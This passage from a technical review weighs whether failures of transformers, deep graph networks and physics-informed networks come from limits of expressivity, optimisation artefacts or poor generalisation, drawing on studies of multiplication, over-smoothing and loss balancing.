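Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, accepts that transformers have enough capacity to multiply numbers of a fixed length, but disputes the reason they struggle. Wei argues that the long-range dependency comes from writing the digits in a line, and instead places binary numbers on a two-dimensional grid, where cell $(i,j)$ starts with the product $a_i b_j$. Values move diagonally into the first column, where the products for each digit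 add up, and carries then move along that column. Each cell needs information only from its immediate neighbours. A convolutional network with 321 weights learned this rule from numbers of two to six bits. When applied repeatedly, it correctly multiplied every tested pair, at lengths of up to 4,096 bits.

This proves that multiplication has a purely local solution, but not that the layout explains the success. The grid already contains every product of two bits, the training supervised each intermediate step instead of only the final answer, and the architecture was also different. Five other architectures, three of them transformers, received the same grid and supervision, and all failed on numbers longer than those in training.

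Wei reports that all five models had learned to predict a single step perfectly. That cannot be strictly true of one of them, which processes each cell without any input from neighbouring cells and so cannot move a value from one cell to the next. Most of the training grids had probably already settled, so copying the input would usually have been correct.

Wei treats layout and architecture as inseparable, which fits the results but makes it impossible to blame the layout alone. The two studies also concern different failures, since Wei's transformers failed on longer numbers and Bai and colleagues' network failed on its own training examples. The network trained with implicit chain-of-thought learned the task despite its one-dimensional layout. Wei also describes a transformer whose accuracy on five-digit multiplication rose from 0% to 99.9% through a combination of changes, such as reversing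 the answer, adding layers and starting with short numbers. Wei's objection therefore concerns why the task is hard to learn and does not undermine the diagnosis of an optimisation artefact.

A transformer can also train without difficulty and still do poorly on a long-range task. In *On the Long Range Abilities of Transformers*, Zimerman and Wolf (2023) attributed poor results on Long Range Arena, a benchmark with sequences of 1,000 to 16,000 symbols, to generalisation. When they included the validation examples in the training data, large transformers reached nearly 100%. The networks could therefore fit those examples, although they may have memorised them instead of learning a general rule. Zimerman and Wolf based their argument against vanishing gradients on the architecture, in which attention connects any two positions directly.

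### Testing seven theories of transformers

In October 2026, Altabaa and colleagues, whose parity networks failed on their own training data, compared seven theories of transformers on 19 tasks. Six theories concern what a transformer can express, and the seventh, based on sensitivity, concerns what it can learn. The team trained four-layer transformers on inputs of increasing size and counted a task as easy if at least one run solved it at the largest size. No theory matched all the results.

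The best score went to C-RASP, the programming language based on counting, which matched 16 of the 19 grades. But a theory earns credit for every task it correctly calls hard, whatever made the training fail. The causes differ between tasks:

| Task | Result | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up a key, with attention forced to be uniform | needs enormous width | limit of expressivity, with a proof |
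| Deciding whether a path connects two nodes | failed even on graphs with 8 nodes | unclear |
| Parity | failed even on training data | failure of learning |
| Deciding whether a graph contains a given edge | failed with one label per graph, mostly succeeded with a label for every edge | failure of learning |
| Binary addition | solved only for short numbers, with large differences between seeds | probably failure of learning |
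| Tracking brackets of unlimited depth in longer strings | succeeded only without a positional encoding | bias from the positional encoding |

The lookup task gives the clearest limit of expressivity. Ordinary attention can find one of $2^m$ keys with a width proportional to $m$. Uniform attention gives every position the same weight, so it cannot focus on the matching key. Altabaa and colleagues prove that a uniform-attention network with depth $D$ and $p$-bit numbers needs a width of at least the order of

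$$\frac{2^m}{D(p+m)}.$$

Ignoring constants, a uniform-attention network with four layers and 16-bit numbers needs a width of about 7,300 to handle 20-bit keys. Trained networks showed the same gap between ordinary and uniform attention. Better training could not fix a uniform-attention network that is too narrow.

The evidence for a limit on graph paths is weaker. Every theorem that applies predicts failure, some only if a standard conjecture holds, but the predictions concern a network of fixed size on graphs of unlimited size. A path in an eight-node graph needs at most seven edges. A network that doubled the length of the paths it covered in each round would cover them all in three rounds, so these theorems do not explain why a four-layer network failed at that size. The same training also failed to teach the network to find a single edge, an easier task.

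For the edge task, Altabaa and colleagues labelled every edge according to whether it matched the query. They also moved the query to the front, so that the network could compare it with each edge as it read the list. The network then solved the task at every size except 128 nodes, where the best run reached 87% on a scale where guessing scores zero. This shows that good weights exist when the query comes first. In the original order, the network has to store all the edges before the query identifies the one that matters, so its failure could have a different cause. Training with the query first but a label only for the final answer would separate the effects of the two changes.

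A failed run in this study may also mean only that learning was slow. Each run used a single learning rate and 2,048 steps of 256 examples, or about half a million examples counting repeats. Bai and colleagues' failed multiplication run used nearly five million. On binary addition, accuracy was still improving with more data, and other researchers have succeeded by changing how the network encodes positions.

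A single success can hide how rarely training finds good weights. When the network had to compute the parity of two or three fixed positions and discover which positions they were, at most one run in 25 succeeded at each length from 64 bits upwards. Altabaa and colleagues still graded the task as easy, which is reasonable for testing expressivity but misleading as a guide to how well training works.

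Positional encodings, which represent each symbol's position in a transformer's input, mainly affected performance on longer inputs. Altabaa and colleagues trained networks of three sizes with nine encodings on inputs of up to size 32, then tested them on inputs of up to size 256. Sinusoidal encodings worked for looking up a symbol by its position, while relative encodings worked for finding the last occurrence of a symbol and reporting what followed it. For brackets of unlimited depth, only one of five seeds in a single configuration, which had no encoding, succeeded at the full length. If a network had solved the training lengths but failed on longer inputs, it had failed to generalise. Because the encoding is part of the architecture, success with one encoding does not show that good weights exist with another.

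### Deep graph networks

A graph neural network computes a list of features for every node in a graph, such as each paper in a network of citations. In a typical layer, each node averages its neighbours' features, usually along with its own. The layer then applies a weight matrix and ReLU:

$$X^{(l+1)} = \text{ReLU}\left(P\,X^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right),$$

where each row of $X$ belongs to one node and $P$ does the averaging. More layers let more distant nodes influence each other, but accuracy often falls after the first few.

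The usual explanation is over-smoothing: repeated averaging makes the nodes so alike that the network cannot tell them apart. *Tackling Over-Smoothing for General Graph Convolutional Networks* (2020) describes this as a loss of expressive power, and blames it for an eight-layer network that did not converge properly. *Analyzing the Effect of Embedding Norms and Singular Values to Oversmoothing* (2025) summarises the main theoretical support, a result by Oono and Suzuki. If $d$ measures how far the features are from a set that contains almost no information about individual nodes, then

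$$d\left(X^{(l)}\right) \le (s\lambda)^l\, d\left(X^{(0)}\right),$$

where $s$ is the largest singular value of the weight matrices and $\lambda$, which is below 1, depends on the graph.

The bound guarantees a collapse only if $s\lambda$ is below 1. Cong, Ramezani and Mahdavi (2021) point out in *On Provable Benefits of Depth in Training Graph Convolutional Networks* that this condition is often unrealistic. On Cora, a standard citation network, $\lambda$ is 0.9964, and a square matrix with ordinary random weights has an $s$ of about 2. In their experiments, $d$ fell with depth in untrained networks but rose in trained ones.

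Their most direct evidence is training accuracy. Without dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and weight decay, their networks reached high training accuracy on Cora at every depth they tried, although deeper ones needed more steps. These networks could therefore represent the training labels. Their test accuracy still fell with depth, which is a failure to generalise. *Revisiting Over-smoothing in Deep GCNs* (2020) had similarly argued that deep networks start out over-smoothed and learn to reverse it, and that overfitting may be the main reason for the lower accuracy.

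Arroyo, Gravina and colleagues (2025), in *On Vanishing Gradients, Over-Smoothing, and Over-Squashing in GNNs*, trace the problem to vanishing gradients. For a layer without ReLU, the squared singular values of the Jacobian are

$$\lambda_i^2\,\mu_j,$$

where $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the averaging matrix and $\mu_j$ are those of $WW^\top$. No $\lambda_i$ is larger than 1 in size, so averaging can only add to any shrinkage from the weights. If every layer shrinks every signal, all the features also converge to zero, which makes the nodes identical.

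To test this, they added a memory that carries each node's features from layer to layer. When they set the memory's eigenvalues close to 1, accuracy on Cora no longer fell with depth. This supports their account, but the memory also keeps the nodes distinct, so the repair removes both suspected causes. The repair also changes the architecture, so it does not show that the original network had good weights.

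The Dirichlet energy, a common measure of over-smoothing, can be misleading because it depends on the scale of the features. It is the sum of the squared differences between the features of neighbouring nodes. If all the features shrink to a tenth of their size, the energy falls to a hundredth, although the nodes are no more alike in relative terms. Cong and colleagues avoided this problem in one of their tests by rescaling the features before comparing them.

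Park, Choi and colleagues argue in *The Oversmoothing Fallacy* (2025) that many studies mistook shrinking features for over-smoothing. They measured how node differences changed through 128-layer networks, then removed parts of each layer. The differences shrank at about the same rate without the averaging step, but much more slowly when only averaging remained.

Park and colleagues used Xavier initialisation with ReLU, as many graph-network studies and software libraries do. This combination is known to shrink features in ordinary networks too, and after 100 layers it leaves only about $10^{-15}$ of the features' typical length. On Cora, by contrast, 100 rounds of averaging leave about 70% of a pattern that fades at the rate $\lambda$, although other patterns can fade much faster. Some of the evidence for over-smoothing may therefore come from an initialisation that does not suit ReLU. Park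 and colleagues trained networks of up to 1,024 layers using residual connections and batch normalisation.

Keriven (2025) argues in *Backward Oversmoothing* that graph networks also have a problem specific to them, in which the errors that backpropagation sends towards the input become smooth, as the node features do. Keriven objects that Arroyo and colleagues assume layers that shrink every signal, whereas node features can become alike without going to zero.

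The mechanism is easiest to see without ReLU. Let $B^{(k)}$ contain the derivatives of the loss with respect to each node's output at layer $k$. If each row of $P$ sums to 1, then

$$B^{(k)} = P^\top B^{(k+1)}\left(W^{(k+1)}\right)^\top \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathbf 1^\top B^{(k)} = \mathbf 1^\top B^{(k+1)}\left(W^{(k+1)}\right)^\top,$$

where multiplying by $\mathbf 1^\top$ adds up the nodes. If that total is zero at the output, it is therefore zero at every layer. Suppose the last layer receives the same features $f$ for every node. Its weight gradient is then $f\,\mathbf 1^\top B$, so training the last layer brings the total error to zero.

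The gradients for all the other weights then disappear too. In the later layers, the gradient is the total error, which is zero, multiplied by features that are the same for every node. In the earliest layers, repeated averaging has spread the errors over the nodes in fixed proportions, so if the total is zero, each error is close to zero. The predictions for individual nodes can still be badly wrong, because their errors cancel in the total. The same kind of cancellation left the dead exclusive-or network with a gradient of zero.

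Keriven proves a version of this result that allows for nonlinear activations. In an experiment, the gradients of a 100-layer graph network fell to nearly zero while its loss stayed high. This did not happen in an ordinary network of the same depth. Keriven argues that larger weights could counteract the smoothing and give a lower loss, but that training does not find them. If so, the failure is an optimisation artefact. This is compatible with Cong and colleagues' successes, since their larger benchmark experiments used at most 16 layers.

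The competing explanations predict different measurements:

| Explanation | Length of node features | Differences between nodes after rescaling | Weight gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-smoothing alone | can stay normal | shrink | can stay normal until the last layer has trained |
| Features shrink to zero | shrinks | can remain | shrink |
| Forward and backward smoothing | can stay normal | shrink | near zero in every layer once the last layer has trained |

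Some recent papers still support over-smoothing as an explanation for failures in deep graph networks. *Statistical physics analysis of graph neural networks* (2025) proves that, in one mathematically solvable setting, a network needs residual connections to avoid over-smoothing as it gets deeper. Zhu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Shaped Deep Graph Learning*, treat over-smoothing as a form of synchronisation between nodes. They report better results at depth from two designs, one that creates differences between nodes and one that keeps signals from dying out or growing too fast. The second design could also prevent vanishing gradients, so its success is consistent with both explanations. A cleaner test would change only the initial weights of a plain graph network.

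### Networks that solve differential equations

A physics-informed network represents the solution of a differential equation. Its loss has two main parts:

$$L = L_{\text{equation}} + L_{\text{conditions}}.$$

The equation loss measures how badly the network's output violates the equation, and a second loss measures how badly it violates the initial and boundary conditions. Many functions can satisfy the equation alone, so a network that violates the conditions can have a small equation loss and still be wrong.

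Wang, Teng and Perdikaris found in 2021 that the equation term could produce much larger gradients than the boundary conditions. The equation's derivatives help to explain why. Suppose the output contains a small error $\varepsilon\sin(\omega x)$. Its mean square is $\varepsilon^2/2$, but if the equation contains a second derivative, the resulting violation has a mean square of $\omega^4\varepsilon^2/2$. At $\omega = 10$, the equation term is 10,000 times as sensitive to the error as a direct comparison of values.

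Wang, Teng and Perdikaris proposed repairing the failure by giving the conditions more weight during training, based on the ratio of the two loss terms' gradients. This does not change the function class, and it keeps the same target because an exact solution makes both terms zero whatever their weights. If the reweighted network succeeds, the original failure was an optimisation artefact. They also proposed a new architecture, but improvements that depend on it do not provide the same evidence about the original network.

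Krishnapriyan and colleagues (2021) tested whether the networks had enough capacity. One of their examples was the convection equation, which describes a pattern moving at speed $\beta$:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + \beta\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial x} = 0.$$

Ordinary training worked at low speeds but failed at higher ones, such as $\beta = 30$. Training the same kind of network at a low speed first and then raising $\beta$ gradually greatly reduced the error. Good weights therefore existed for the harder equation, but training that started directly at the high speed had failed to find them.

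By 2025, researchers were still debating the cause. Wang, Bhartari and colleagues focused on conflicts in direction, where the gradients of the two terms point against each other, so a step that improves one term makes the other worse. The cosine between the gradients can detect this conflict, which a comparison of norms would miss. They found that an optimiser that accounts for curvature reduced the conflict and gave more accurate solutions.

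Xu and colleagues, also in 2025, attributed several well-known failures to rounding error. L-BFGS, a common optimiser, passed its convergence test too early when using 32-bit numbers and stopped at a wrong solution, but with 64-bit numbers it continued and solved the same equations. The architecture and the balance between the loss terms had not changed, so unbalanced gradients alone cannot explain those failures.
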